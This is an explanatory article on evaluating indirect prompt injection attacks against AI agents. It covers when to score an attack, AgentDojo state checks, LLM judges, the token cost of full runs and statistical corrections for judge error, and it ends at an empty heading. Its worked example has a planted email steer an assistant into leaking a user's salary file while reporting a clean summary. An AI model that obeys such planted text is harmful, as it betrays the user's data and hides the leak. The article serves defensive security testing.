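# Scoring attacks on AI agents with a language-model judge: reliability, calibration and the cost of full runs

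## How an attack on an agent is run and scored

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools, such as an email client or a file search, reads what they return, and repeats this until it finishes the user's task. Some of the text it reads comes from strangers, who can put instructions in it. To learn how often an agent obeys such instructions, testers attack it in a simulated environment and measure the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that count as successful under a stated rule. Most of the difficulty is in defining that rule, which must specify what point in the run determines success and who or what judges it. In many tests, the judge is a second language model.

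### One attack, step by step

Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) formally describe the agent loop in *Breaking Agent Backbones*. At step *t* the model receives a context made up of the system prompt, the conversation so far and descriptions of the available tools. It returns text, a tool call or both. Ordinary program code carries out the tool call and builds the context for step *t* + 1 from the old context and the result. The loop ends when the output signals completion or the step counter reaches a limit. The model keeps no state between calls, so each context has to contain everything the model needs for the next step. A *full run* is the whole loop, from the user's request until the agent stops, with tools and environment in place.

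An *indirect prompt injection* is an attack that places instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, instead of sending them to the model directly. Shaw explains in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) that the attack can work because the model receives the user's request and the retrieved email as one stream of text, and nothing in the structure of that text separates instructions from data. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls the same attack "agent hijacking" in its January 2025 technical post, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*.

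Take an assistant with access to its user's inbox and cloud drive.

1. The user writes: "Summarise my unread email."
2. The model returns a call to the inbox tool. Nothing hostile has entered its context yet.
3. The tool returns six messages. One of them, from an outside sender, tells the assistant to forward the user's private salary file to an outside address.
4. The program calls the model again, this time with the attacker's text in the context. The output is the **first response**. Suppose it is a call that searches the drive for the salary file.
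5. The search finds the file, and the model calls the email tool with the file attached and the outside address as recipient. This is the **later tool call**.
6. The email tool sends the message. The sent folder now holds it, and this is part of the **final state**.
7. The model writes its **final message** to the user, a tidy summary of six emails.

A tester could score the attack at any of the four points in bold, and the results may differ. At step 4 the agent has taken on the attacker's task, but nothing has left the drive. The call at step 5 is much better evidence of a successful attack, if the scorer checks the recipient and the attachment. Shaw re-scored 258 recorded attack runs to see how much such details matter. The ASR was 21.7% when any use of the attacker's chosen tool counted as a success, and 1.2% when the arguments also had to match the attacker's. The user's task and the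 attacker's often need the same tool, such as a database query, so under the looser rule an agent could count as compromised even if it ignored the attack and did its job.

The final state shows whether the agent sent the file. The final message is poor evidence of that, but it shows whether the user had any chance of noticing. Dziemian (2026) reports on a public competition, run by the security company Gray Swan, that tested whether attackers could hijack an agent without the user finding out. To judge this, a tester needs both the final state and the final message.

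The useful definition of "first response" is the agent's first output after the attacker's text has entered its context, including any tool call it proposes. The agent's literal first output is the inbox call at step 2, which cannot show manipulation because the agent has not yet read the hostile email and would make the same call without one.

There are two ways to get there. The tester can start the agent normally and let it run until it has read the email. Or the tester can prefill the context, which means writing out the user's request, the inbox call and the tool's result with the attack already in it, and then asking the model for a single output. Prefilling works because the model has no memory outside the context. (A frozen agent state with an attack inserted is what Bazinska and colleagues call a threat snapshot.)

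When the agent is left to run, the attack may never reach the model, a risk that prefilling avoids. Shaw audited a test program that inserted the attacker's text only when a free-text field matched one of four fixed strings. For 39 of 43 attacks it did not match, so the agent ran against the shared environment's default content. The program raised no error and counted all 39 as trials. *What Counts as the Same Task?* (2026) guards against this by recording exposure separately, counting a run as exposed only when the tool messages shown to the model contain the inserted text. An agent may also never open the poisoned email. That is a real failure for the attacker, but it doesn't show how the model reacts to the text, so anyone publishing an ASR should state whether the denominator includes such runs.

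### State checks, and how AgentDojo uses them

A *state check* is code that determines success from the agent's tool calls or the environment's final state. AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), relies on such checks. It simulates four settings: an office workspace (with email, calendar and cloud drive), a Slack team chat, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting stores its data as objects that the tools can read and change. A *user task* consists of a request and a function that tests whether the agent fulfilled it. An *injection task* consists of an attacker's goal and a function that tests whether the goal was met. Both functions take the model's output and the environment before and after the run, and return true or false.

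In the email example, the user's function would check the summary for the right content, and the attacker's function would check for a new sent message with the outside address and the salary file. Both can return true in the same run, because an assistant can write a faultless summary and also leak the file. *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injections, states that its AgentDojo rates for user-task success and attack success are not mutually exclusive. The 2024 paper describes "utility under attack" more narrowly, as solving the user's task "without any adversarial side effects", so figures under that name are worth checking for what they measure before they are compared.

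Code of this kind always gives the same verdict on the same record, and the wording of an email can't persuade it to change that verdict. But it counts exactly what its programmer specified, even when that isn't a security violation. One AgentDojo check counts an injection as successful if the agent opens a fixed web address. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) found that this affected 29 of 2,940 runs, and a manual review of all 29 found no security violation. An error of about 1% is small in most settings, but not for an agent whose total ASR is 1%.

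Checks can also be too strict. One travel task asks the hijacked agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and to email out the user's personal information. The attack succeeded 0% of the time in the 2024 tests of GPT-4o, though the agent often did one of the two. *Render Before Reading* (2026) therefore reports both the strict rate and a relaxed one that also counts attempts at the harmful action, such as a call to the right tool with wrong or missing arguments. Sometimes the fault is in the environment. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a case where the inserted text overwrites the bill that the user wants paid. No agent could complete that task, so a failed user-task check there gives no information about the agent.

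AgentDojo is still widely used in 2026, but in altered form, and two papers that report "ASR on AgentDojo" can have few scenarios in common. The first version had 629 pairs of user task and injection task, while version 1.2.1 has 949, according to *SecOPD*. All the added pairs are in the workspace setting, which grew from 240 to 560. CAISI fixed bugs in the scenarios, added attacker goals such as mass theft of files, and published its modified copy. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* packages the benchmark so that a tester can start it with one command. Many studies run only part of the benchmark. *Render Before Reading* uses 130 pairs, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) uses 80.

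### People and language models as judges

A *human label* is a person's verdict on a response or a run. A person can catch what no programmer anticipated, for example that the assistant pasted the salary figures into a calendar invitation instead of attaching the file. But people are slow, they can judge only the part of the record that the tester shows them, and they disagree. They can disagree even about whether a test case counts as an attack, before they judge whether it succeeded. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, define planted content as an injection when it tries to influence a decision that its source has no right to determine. The email example is an easy case because an outside sender has no say over where the user's files go. Two annotators reviewed 111 draft test cases against three conditions. They agreed in 84.7% of cases on whether the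 user's request settled the disputed decision against the attacker, and in 92.8% and 98.2% on the other two conditions.

An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted or trained to decide whether an attack succeeded. Its only evidence is the text in its prompt, and what it measures depends heavily on its instructions. The judge of Hofer and colleagues is a useful example because they publish its full prompt. It receives the user's task, the attacker's goal, the inserted text, the tool calls that would fulfil the goal, the agent's response and the tools the agent actually called. It scores only the agent's first response, from 1 to 10. The judge is told that this response may be the first of several turns and that it should give high scores for "partial progress and clear intent". An agent that explicitly commits to sending the email can therefore get a 9 or a 10 before it has sent anything.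 The search for the salary file at step 4 could also score that high.

The scoring is generous because Hofer and colleagues use the score to guide an automated search for attacks, and a ten-point scale that rewards partial success gives the search more information than a yes or no. But a judge that follows such instructions perfectly will still sometimes contradict a state check.

The judge can also misread the response. Scoring attacks adds another risk, because the judge may read the attacker's own words. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote their checks in code because an injection strong enough to hijack the agent might hijack the evaluating model too. Zhang and colleagues use both code and a judge. Code checks amounts, recipients and other exact values. Where the outcome is free text, code first extracts the relevant field, and the judge answers one yes-or-no question about that field without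 seeing the rest of the run. On a sample of runs, human annotators agreed with the automatic scores in 97.2% of judgments. This figure covers code and judge together, so the judge's own accuracy could be lower.

### From verdicts to rates

Once every attempt has a verdict, ASR can be computed in more than one way. The rate *per attempt* is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. Gray Swan's competition reported its rates this way, over more than 272,000 attempts. The rate *per scenario* is the share of successes across repeated attempts at one pairing of user task and attacker's goal. If every scenario had the same number of attempts, the average of the per-scenario rates equals the per-attempt rate. Otherwise, scenarios with more attempts count for more in the per-attempt rate.

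The rate *over several attempts*, which Hofer and colleagues call Success@N, counts a scenario as broken if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. AgentDojo has a variant in which each attempt is a different attack. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For *p* = 5% and *k* = 25, that chance is 72%, so an attacker who sends 25 emails will probably break an agent that a single email rarely breaks.

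Real scenarios are not equally easy to break, though. CAISI measured an average ASR of 57% over five attacker goals on a single attempt, and 80% over 25 attempts. If every scenario had a 57% chance of breaking on each attempt, 25 attempts would have broken practically all of them. The ASR reached only 80%, so some scenarios break easily and others almost never. Hofer and colleagues saw something similar with GPT-5. Two versions of one attack method had nearly the same ASR, 4.5% and 4.7%, but over four independent attempts the first broke about 14% of the task pairs and the second 30%.

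All of these rates take the verdicts as given. To describe how far a judge's verdicts are off, one needs cases for which the truth is known from a trusted label. Here is an invented set of 200 attempts:

| | Attack succeeded | Attack failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge marks success | 36 | 16 | 52 |
| Judge marks failure | 4 | 144 | 148 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

*Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of successful attacks that the judge marks as successful, here 36 of 40, or 90%. The *false positive rate* is the share of failed attacks that it marks as successful, here 16 of 160, or 10%. *Precision* is the share of marked successes that are real, here 36 of 52, or 69%. The judge's marks would give an ASR of 26%, when the true ASR is 20%. Precision also depends on how often attacks succeed. If only 10 of the 200 attacks had worked, a judge with the same sensitivity and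 false positive rate would mark 9 of those and 19 failed attacks as successful, and its precision would drop to 32%.

The column headings in that table don't specify whether "succeeded" refers to the agent's first response or to the final state of the run. Suppose the judge reads the first response in the email example, the search for the salary file, and marks a success, but when the tester lets the run continue, no email goes out. Perhaps the search found nothing, or the agent stopped to ask the user for details, as Hofer and colleagues often saw GPT-5 do. Measured against the final state, the verdict is a false positive, even though the judge may have read the response correctly, since the agent had started on the attacker's task. A false negative is also possible if the first response is a harmless call to open the next message, the judge marks a failure, and the agent forwards the file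 two steps later.

Any first-response score needs two checks, one of whether the judge read the response correctly and one of whether the response predicts the outcome. The first requires a trusted label on the response, and the second requires a full run. A tester who only compares first-response verdicts with final states gets a single error rate that combines both problems, and cannot tell from it whether to replace the judge or run the agent for longer.

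## What a full run costs and what a first-response score saves

Testers put up with these two sources of error because a first response costs less than a full run, and an evaluation needs a lot of runs. The bill is a product:

cost of an evaluation = candidate attacks × scenarios × repeats × cost per run

Debenedetti and colleagues estimated in 2024 that one pass over AgentDojo's original 629 pairs cost about $35 with GPT-4o, or 5.6 cents a run. At that rate, 25 passes would cost $875, and doing the same for five attacks would cost about $4,400. Testing several defences multiplies the cost again. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025), running 192 banking scenarios cost about $8 with GPT-4o, and running them against four defences cost about $32.

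Automated searches for attacks need far more runs. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) train a model to write attacks and allow it up to 260 trials on each pair. Across AgentDojo's current 949 pairs, that is up to 246,740 full runs against a single target, which would cost nearly $14,000 at 5.6 cents each. The actual number of runs is lower because the search on a pair ends once an attack works and the agent also completes the user's task.

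### Why the number of runs is hard to cut

The tests CAISI published in January 2025 give a reason to keep each of the first three factors. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the percentages are out of date, but the reasons still hold.

An agent can look safer than it is when it is tested against too few attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time in the workspace setting. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks specifically for the model being tested, developing them on some user tasks and testing them on others, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time. The choice of scenarios also matters because success depends on the attacker's goal. CAISI's five goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Success rates for some goals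 were far above or below the average.

Repeated attempts matter because a model can respond differently to the same input, which is how CAISI's average success rate rose from 57% to 80% over 25 attempts. A tester who tries each scenario once can estimate the single-attempt rate, but can't tell which failed attacks would have succeeded within 25 attempts. If real attackers can easily try again, the rate over several attempts is the one that matters.

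Testers often leave out scenarios. Chen and colleagues tested three models on all 949 AgentDojo pairs but tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on only the 144 banking pairs, citing API cost (the provider's charge for using the model). On those banking pairs, their attack had an ASR of 12.6% against Claude and 36.6% against GPT-5-nano, so Claude did much better, possibly helped by an extra filter at the service that hosted it. The ASR against GPT-5-nano on all 949 pairs was 11.5%, and comparing that figure with Claude's 12.6% would make the two models look about equally robust.

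The remaining factor is the cost per run, which is what a first-response score reduces.

### How the tokens add up

Providers charge by the token, a piece of text that is often a word or part of one. Because the model has no memory between calls, every call resends the whole history, and the tester pays for the same email again each time the agent takes another step. Kumar and Pandey (2026), in *TurnCost*, write the context at each turn as the starting context plus all earlier outputs and tool results. If the context starts at *C* tokens and grows by *g* tokens a call, a run of *N* calls reads

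*N* × *C* + *g* × *N*(*N* − 1)/2

input tokens in total. The second term grows with the square of the number of calls. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), a study of how agents load the servers that run them, likewise describes input as growing quadratically with the number of turns.

In a hypothetical run of ten calls, the context starts at 4,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 with each call. The full run therefore uses 4,000 + 5,000 + … + 13,000 = 85,000 input tokens. For a first-response score, the tester gives the model a 4,000-token context that already contains the attack, asks for one response, and sends a 3,000-token prompt to the judge. This uses 7,000 input tokens, so the full run uses about 12 times as many.

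The difference in price is smaller, because providers give a discount on repeated text. When a call begins with the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse the work it did on that text (*prefix caching*). *ENVOPT* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on making agents' environments cheaper to work in, lists cached input tokens at a tenth of the normal price for two models. A million cached tokens cost $0.10 instead of $1 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and $0.075 instead of $0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini.

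The ten-call run reads 13,000 tokens for the first time and 72,000 again. At a tenth of the price, those 72,000 cost as much as 7,200 new tokens. The run then costs as much as 20,200 new tokens, and the ratio falls from 12 to about 3. (Haiku 4.5 also charges $1.25 per million tokens to store text in the cache for five minutes, which would raise the ratio to about 3.4.)

The saving depends heavily on the length of the run. The table uses the same invented numbers and compares each full run with the first-response score, which uses 7,000 tokens.

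| Calls in the full run | Input tokens read | Ratio without caching | Cost in new tokens, with caching | Ratio with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22,000 | 3.1 | 8,500 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 85,000 | 12.1 | 20,200 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 270,000 | 38.6 | 47,700 | 6.8 |

With caching, a first-response score saves very little money on tasks as short as the salary-file attack in the previous section, which takes four calls. It saves even less if the tester lets the agent run until it has read the email instead of prefilling the context. Two calls and the judge then cost the same as 8,400 new tokens, compared with 8,500 for the entire run, and a state check on the finished run uses no tokens.

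The share of the discount that testers get varies. Kumar and Pandey simulated the cache on 600 published runs of coding agents, whose median length was between 60 and 134 turns depending on the set-up. Assuming near-ideal caching, they found that 98.6% of input tokens would come from the cache and that ignoring the cache would overstate costs about sevenfold. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for different kinds of users, the cached share was 68%. At that share, the ten-call run would cost the same as 33,000 new tokens, and the ratio would be nearly 5.

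### Output, waiting and set-up

Output tokens are fewer but more expensive, at five times the input price for Haiku 4.5 and six times for GPT-5.4-mini. The ten-call run produces ten outputs, while the short score produces two, the response and the verdict. How much this affects the total depends on how much the models write. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that cached input was the largest cost in every phase of a coding agent's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. For agents that reason at length before each step, output can cost more than input. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test of everyday assistants, estimates 100 million input tokens and 50 million output tokens for each agent. At the prices it lists for Gemini 3 Flash, the input costs $50 and the output $150.

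A full run also takes time, because each call has to wait for the result of the one before. *Video2World* (2026), which tests coding agents on building interactive simulations from video, reports about 1,044 hours of agent time for nine methods on 222 tasks, or about half an hour a run. A tester with a fixed list of attacks can run many of them side by side. But when a search uses the result of one attack to write the next, the attacks have to run in sequence and their times add up.

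A full run also needs an environment for the agent to act in. To test whether a hijacked agent would download and run a hostile program, CAISI gave it a command line on a Linux system inside a container, a sealed-off stand-in for the user's computer. Prefilling needs only the text that such a system would have returned. Published costs often leave out the environment. For example, the figures in *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a test of agents that use websites, exclude hosting.

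### What full runs have cost

AgentDojo runs are at the low end, at a few cents each. For longer work, *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) quotes the cost of ordinary tasks, without attacks, from the OpenHands Index, a public leaderboard that lists what it costs to run recent models through the OpenHands agent. In June 2026, one pass over the 500 software bugs of SWE-bench Verified cost $715 with Claude 5, $760 with GPT-5.5 and $935 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, or $1.43 to $1.87 a task. One pass over the 517 tasks of SWE-bench Multimodal cost $2,270 with Claude 5. An attack test on an agent doing work of this length would probably cost a similar amount per run, though a hijacked agent may stop sooner or carry on longer.

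The choice of model can affect cost more than the choice of task. One pass through GAIA's 165 tasks cost $122 with GPT-5.5 and $1,305 with Claude 5. In *PersonaCUABench*, a run cost $1.60 on average at list prices without the cache discount, ranging from $0.26 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to $3.26 for Kimi K3. These differences followed the price per token more than the number of steps. When Kumar and Pandey held prices fixed, the number of turns explained 84% of the variation in log cost between runs, and the average size of a tool result explained only 4%.

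*Risky-Bench* is closer to an attack test. It made about 1,000 runs for each of seven agents, averaging 20 turns per run, and estimates the total cost at $1,500. That figure is rough, since the paper's token counts and prices give about $2,400. At either total, a run cost well under a dollar.

The cost of a full run is hard to predict even when the model and task are known. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times on each problem in SWE-bench Verified, and the most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same task. The models' own advance estimates of their token use were consistently too low and had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use, so a small pilot is a safer basis for a budget.

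The judge accounts for very little of these bills. In *WebArena-Pro*, running coding agents on 300 tasks cost between $166 and $689, while judging the results with a small open model cost less than $4. In *PersonaCUABench*, the judges and simulated users together cost about $202, against $4,737 for the agents. Replacing an LLM judge with code therefore saves little if the agent still runs to the end. The judge is a much larger share of a first-response score, 3,000 of the 7,000 tokens in the invented example, so a cheap judge matters more there. How often the tester calls the judge also matters. Shi and colleagues, who predict an agent's outcome before its run ends, avoid an LLM judge because calling one at every step would offset the savings from stopping early.

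### The costs that remain

Scoring a first response still requires someone to prepare a context for each scenario, either by writing the user's request, the tool calls and the tool results, or by recording them from a real run up to the point where the attack enters. The tester can reuse that context for every attack and every repeat on the scenario, so this method is most worthwhile in large searches. But when the developer changes the agent's tools or system prompt, the tester has to rebuild the contexts.

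Attacks that score well also need full runs before anyone can claim that they work, so the added cost is proportional to the number of attacks the tester selects.

The judge needs a *calibration set*, which consists of cases that have both the judge's verdict and a trusted label. Suppose two people each label 200 first responses, taking three minutes per response and earning $30 an hour. That takes 20 hours and costs $600, about the cost of 17 passes over the original AgentDojo with GPT-4o. To check whether the first responses predict the outcomes, the tester also has to run all 200 cases to the end. This adds about $11 at 5.6 cents a run, or $300 at $1.50 a run.

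These costs are fixed, so a first-response score pays for itself only after enough attempts:

attempts needed = fixed costs / (cost of a full run − cost of a first-response score)

If the short score costs a third of a full run, as in the ten-call example with caching, it saves 3.7 cents on a 5.6-cent run, and the tester needs about 16,000 attempts to recover the $611. On a $1.50 run it saves a dollar, so the tester needs 900 attempts to recover the $900. On these invented but plausible figures, a single pass over AgentDojo's 949 pairs is too small to justify the short score, but a search with hundreds of trials per pair could easily justify it.

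## How judge errors change a measured success rate, and how to correct for them

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of how often attacks would succeed under an ideal criterion, such as an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks a written policy. Nobody observes that rate directly, and the judge only approximates the criterion. But with a calibration set, the tester can estimate how often the judge errs in each direction and correct the ASR.

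The same correction recovers either the rate of obedience in the first response or the rate of success at the end of a full run, depending on which one the labels record.

### From the true rate to the measured rate

The attacks that a judge marks as successful are a mix of real successes and failures that it misread. So

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

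*ATTCK-R* (Rahman, Rohde and colleagues, 2026) reports the counts this formula needs. Its attacks are jailbreaks, which try to get a chatbot to give answers it should refuse. The judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, therefore reads chat responses instead of tool calls. Two doctoral students in cybersecurity labelled 279 samples and settled disagreements by discussion.

| | People: violation | People: no violation | Total |
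|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: violation | 104 | 15 | 119 |
| Judge: no violation | 18 | 142 | 160 |
| Total | 122 | 157 | 279 |

The judge's sensitivity is 104/122, or 85.2%, and its false positive rate is 15/157, or 9.6%. On these samples its overall rate is almost right, 119 violations against the students' 122, because the false alarms nearly make up for the misses. That happens only because 44% of the samples were violations. If 5% of attacks succeed, the same judge measures

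0.8525 × 5% + 0.0955 × 95% = 4.26% + 9.07% = 13.3%

This measured rate is more than two and a half times the true rate, and the judge's precision falls from 87% to 32%. The judge overstates the ASR when the true rate is below 39% and understates it when the true rate is higher. For example, a true rate of 90% is measured as 78%.

The success rate of attacks on leading agents can be lower than this judge's false-alarm rate. In Gray Swan's competition, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. A judge with these error rates would measure those two extremes as 9.9% and 16.0%, so a 17-fold difference in success rate would look like a 1.6-fold difference.

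False alarms also accumulate when the tester counts a scenario as broken after any one success in several attempts. If this judge's errors were independent, it would mark at least one success over 25 attempts in 92% of the scenarios that never broke. The errors probably aren't independent, since a judge tends to repeat its mistakes on similar responses, but the rate would still be far too high. Similarly, Rahman and colleagues count an attack as successful if the judge finds a severe violation at any turn. They put the risk of a spurious success at about 5%, but that is roughly their judge's false alarm rate for severe violations, applied only once. If that rate applies to every verdict, the risk over eight turns is 34%, again assuming independence.

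### Working back to the true rate

Solving the formula for the true rate gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

With the judge from *ATTCK-R*, the correction changes a measured success rate of 50% to 53.4%, and one of 10% to 0.6%. Any measured rate below 9.6% gives a negative estimate. This can happen by chance, or because the judge raises fewer false alarms on these attempts than it did on the calibration set. Rounding a negative estimate up to zero doesn't show that the agent is immune.

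The labels used to estimate the judge's error rates must define success the same way as the rate being corrected. Rahman and colleagues apply the estimator to their own average ASR of 70.6%, after rounding the judge's false positive rate up to 12% and its miss rate up to 15%. They report a corrected rate of 70%, but the estimator gives 80% with those inputs. Neither figure is reliable, because the error rates describe how well the judge detects any violation, while the 70.6% counts only severe ones.

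The denominator, sensitivity minus false positive rate, is called Youden's *J*. It equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one, and it is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a coin toss. The correction multiplies any error in the measured rate by 1/*J*. For the judge above, *J* is 0.76, so an error of one point becomes 1.3 points. For a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 60% each, *J* is 0.2, so the same error becomes five points. At *J* = 0, the verdicts contain no information about the truth, and the formula is undefined because it divides by zero.

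Multiplying the measured ASR by the judge's precision gives only the share of attempts that the judge correctly marked as successes, and leaves out every success that the judge missed. On the 279 samples, this gives 42.7% × 87.4% = 37.3%, while the true rate is 43.7%. The result can instead be too high if the precision comes from a set of attacks that succeeded more often. For example, multiplying a measured ASR of 13.3% by 87.4% gives 11.7%, more than twice the true rate of 5%.

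### Uncertainty from the calibration set

The judge's error rates are themselves estimates. The 9.6% comes from only 15 false alarms, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 5% to 15%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval for the Rogan–Gladen estimator that takes this into account. Without their adjustments for small samples, the variance is

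[*M*(1 − *M*)/*n* + (1 − *T*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *T*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / *J*²

Here *M* is the measured rate over *n* attempts, *T* the corrected rate, *f* the false positive rate, *s* the sensitivity, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the numbers of labelled failures and successes. The first term is the chance variation between attempts. The other two are the uncertainty from estimating *f* and *s* on the calibration set.

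Suppose the judge from *ATTCK-R* measures a success rate of 13.3% over 1,000 attempts. The corrected rate is 5%, plus or minus 6.4 percentage points, so the true rate could be from 0% to about 11%. The calibration set accounts for four-fifths of the variance. Even with unlimited attempts, the interval would only shrink to plus or minus 5.8 points, so the tester should spend money on labels instead of more attacks.

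Which labels matter most depends on the true rate. At 5%, the formula weights the uncertainty in the false positive rate by 0.90 and the uncertainty in the sensitivity by 0.0025, so nearly all the labels should go to failed attacks. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first, such as ten successes and ten failures, and then dividing the rest of the budget by the rule

*m*₀/*m*₁ ≈ (1/*M* − 1) × √(*f*/(1 − *s*))

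For 200 labels in this example, the rule assigns 168 to failures and 32 to successes, which gives an interval of plus or minus 6.3 points, compared with 7.8 for an equal split. The rule assumes a nearly perfect judge, whose measured rate is close to the true one, so it assigns too many labels to successes when most of the measured rate consists of false alarms. Minimising the variance formula directly assigns 188 labels to failures and 12 to successes, but this only narrows the interval to plus or minus 6.1 points.

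The tester doesn't know which attacks succeeded until someone has labelled them. Using the judge's verdicts to choose which cases to label distorts the error rates that the labels are supposed to measure. The tester could instead use successful attacks on a weaker agent, but only if the judge's error rates are the same for both agents.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the success rate without estimating the judge's two error rates. People label a random sample of the attempts, and the judge scores every attempt. The estimate is the judge's success rate on the unlabelled attempts plus the average of human label minus judge verdict on the labelled ones.

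A refined version, PPI++, starts from the labels and uses the judge to adjust them:

estimate = labelled success rate + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled attempts − judge's rate on labelled attempts)

The weight λ determines how much the judge counts. At λ = 0 the estimate is the labelled success rate alone, and at λ = 1 it is ordinary PPI. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the value that gives the smallest variance with *n* unlabelled and *m* labelled attempts:

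λ = *n*/(*n* + *m*) × *T*(1 − *T*) × *J* / [*M*(1 − *M*)]

For example, suppose people label 200 randomly chosen attempts and find 10 successes, or 5%. The judge marks 30 of the 200 (15%) as successes, nine correctly and 21 wrongly. It marks 13% of 1,000 other, unlabelled attempts as successes. Its higher rate on the labelled sample suggests that this sample also contains slightly more successes than usual. The formula gives λ = 0.245, and the estimate is 5% + 0.245 × (13% − 15%) = 4.5%.

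A poor judge does less harm here than in the Rogan–Gladen estimator. As *J* approaches zero, so does λ, and the estimate comes to depend only on the labels. Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, measure a judge's benefit by the number of labels that would give an equally narrow interval without it. In their simulations with 500 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled cases, that number was about 1,100 when the verdicts had a correlation of 0.9 with the truth, and about 500 when the correlation was 0.1.

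They also tried the method on R-Judge, a benchmark of 568 agent conversations that experts labelled for whether the agent's behaviour was a security risk. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, they matched the precision of expert labels alone while using substantially fewer of them.

However, experts found a risk in 52.5% of those conversations, and a judge is less useful when successes are rare. For the judge from *ATTCK-R*, the correlation between verdict and truth is 0.76 when the true success rate is 50% but 0.49 when it is 5%.

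### Which estimator does better

The next table uses that judge's error rates and the variance formulas from Lee and colleagues and from Chen, Lu and colleagues. It assumes 1,000 attempts with only a verdict and 200 randomly chosen attempts that also have a label. Each entry is the half-width of a 95% interval, in percentage points. The entries are rough at a true success rate of 5%, because the labelled sample then contains only about ten successes.

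| True rate | Labels alone | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.0 | 6.1 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 7.2 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

When the true success rate is 5%, averaging the 200 labels and ignoring the judge's verdicts gives a better estimate than Rogan–Gladen or ordinary PPI. Only PPI++ improves on the labels alone, and the gain is small.

Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that this ordering holds in general when the labels come from a large random sample of the same attempts. Ordinary PPI then has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge, and PPI++ has the smallest variance possible for yes-or-no verdicts. In their simulations, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals when the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%.

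Their test on real data is less encouraging. They used votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, and kept only 10% of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen. The 41 to 49 labels alone would give an interval about 0.25 wide, so the judges seem to have added nothing. The judges were weak, with a *J* between 0.14 and 0.46.

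Lee and colleagues work out how good a judge must be before the Rogan–Gladen correction beats using labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and unlabelled attempts are unlimited, both must be at least 85.4% at a true rate of 50%, and at least 95.8% at a true rate of 5%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met this condition at any true rate, though GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

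Very small labelled samples are a problem for PPI too. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites earlier work that found PPI sometimes did worse than labels alone when labels were very scarce. The paper presents a software package, evalstats, that reports no judge-based statistics with fewer than 15 labels. With at least 15, the package's nine PPI-corrected tests kept their rate of false findings at the intended level in simulations that combined several kinds of judge error. For fewer than 50 labels, Martinon and colleagues recommend a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data.

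A tester can also get more out of each label by choosing which attempts to label. The simplest option is to divide the attempts into groups, such as by the tool the agent called, and run PPI++ within each group, since the judge may be reliable for some tools and poor for others. In *active sampling*, the tester labels an attempt with a higher probability when the judge is less certain about it, then weights each label by one over that probability. Suppose the tester labels half of the attempts the judge is unsure about and 5% of those it is confident about. Each label in the confident group then counts as 20 attempts, which keeps the estimate unbiased but means that a single missed attack in that group can change the result a lot.

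*Metric Match* (2026) instead uses the scores of several judge models to select which texts people should label. The goal is to estimate accurately how well a judge agrees with people. A tester can't put the resulting labels directly into the PPI formula, which requires a random sample or known selection probabilities.

### When a calibration set can be reused

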